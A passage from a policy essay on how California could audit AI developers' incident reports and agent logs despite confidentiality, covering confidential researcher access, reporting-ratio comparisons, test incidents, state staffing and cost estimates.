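Confidentiality limits all of these methods. The public cannot see incident reports, so researchers cannot check them for wrong labels as they did in the FDA's database. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the versions legislators see may leave out what companies call trade secrets.

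California could allow some comparison without publishing the reports. It could give approved researchers confidential access, or publish the number of log entries and reports for each developer. If one company reported one in 20 of its logged events and another reported one in 2,000, both might be right, but an auditor would know where to look first. Auditors could also give every developer the same ten invented incidents and compare how they classify them. That would expose no secrets, though a company might take more care over a test than over real incidents.

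The state also needs people who can read an agent's log. The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes, but it has begun to recruit specialists. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists one of its writers, Michael Chen, as now working at the office. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor scheme, which only involved enrolling auditors and taking complaints about them, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Auditing developers' logs would cost extra.

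The office could pay an IVO to read the logs and charge large developers for the service. It would still need a few engineers of its own, because otherwise it would have to accept the IVO's description of an event instead of the developer's.
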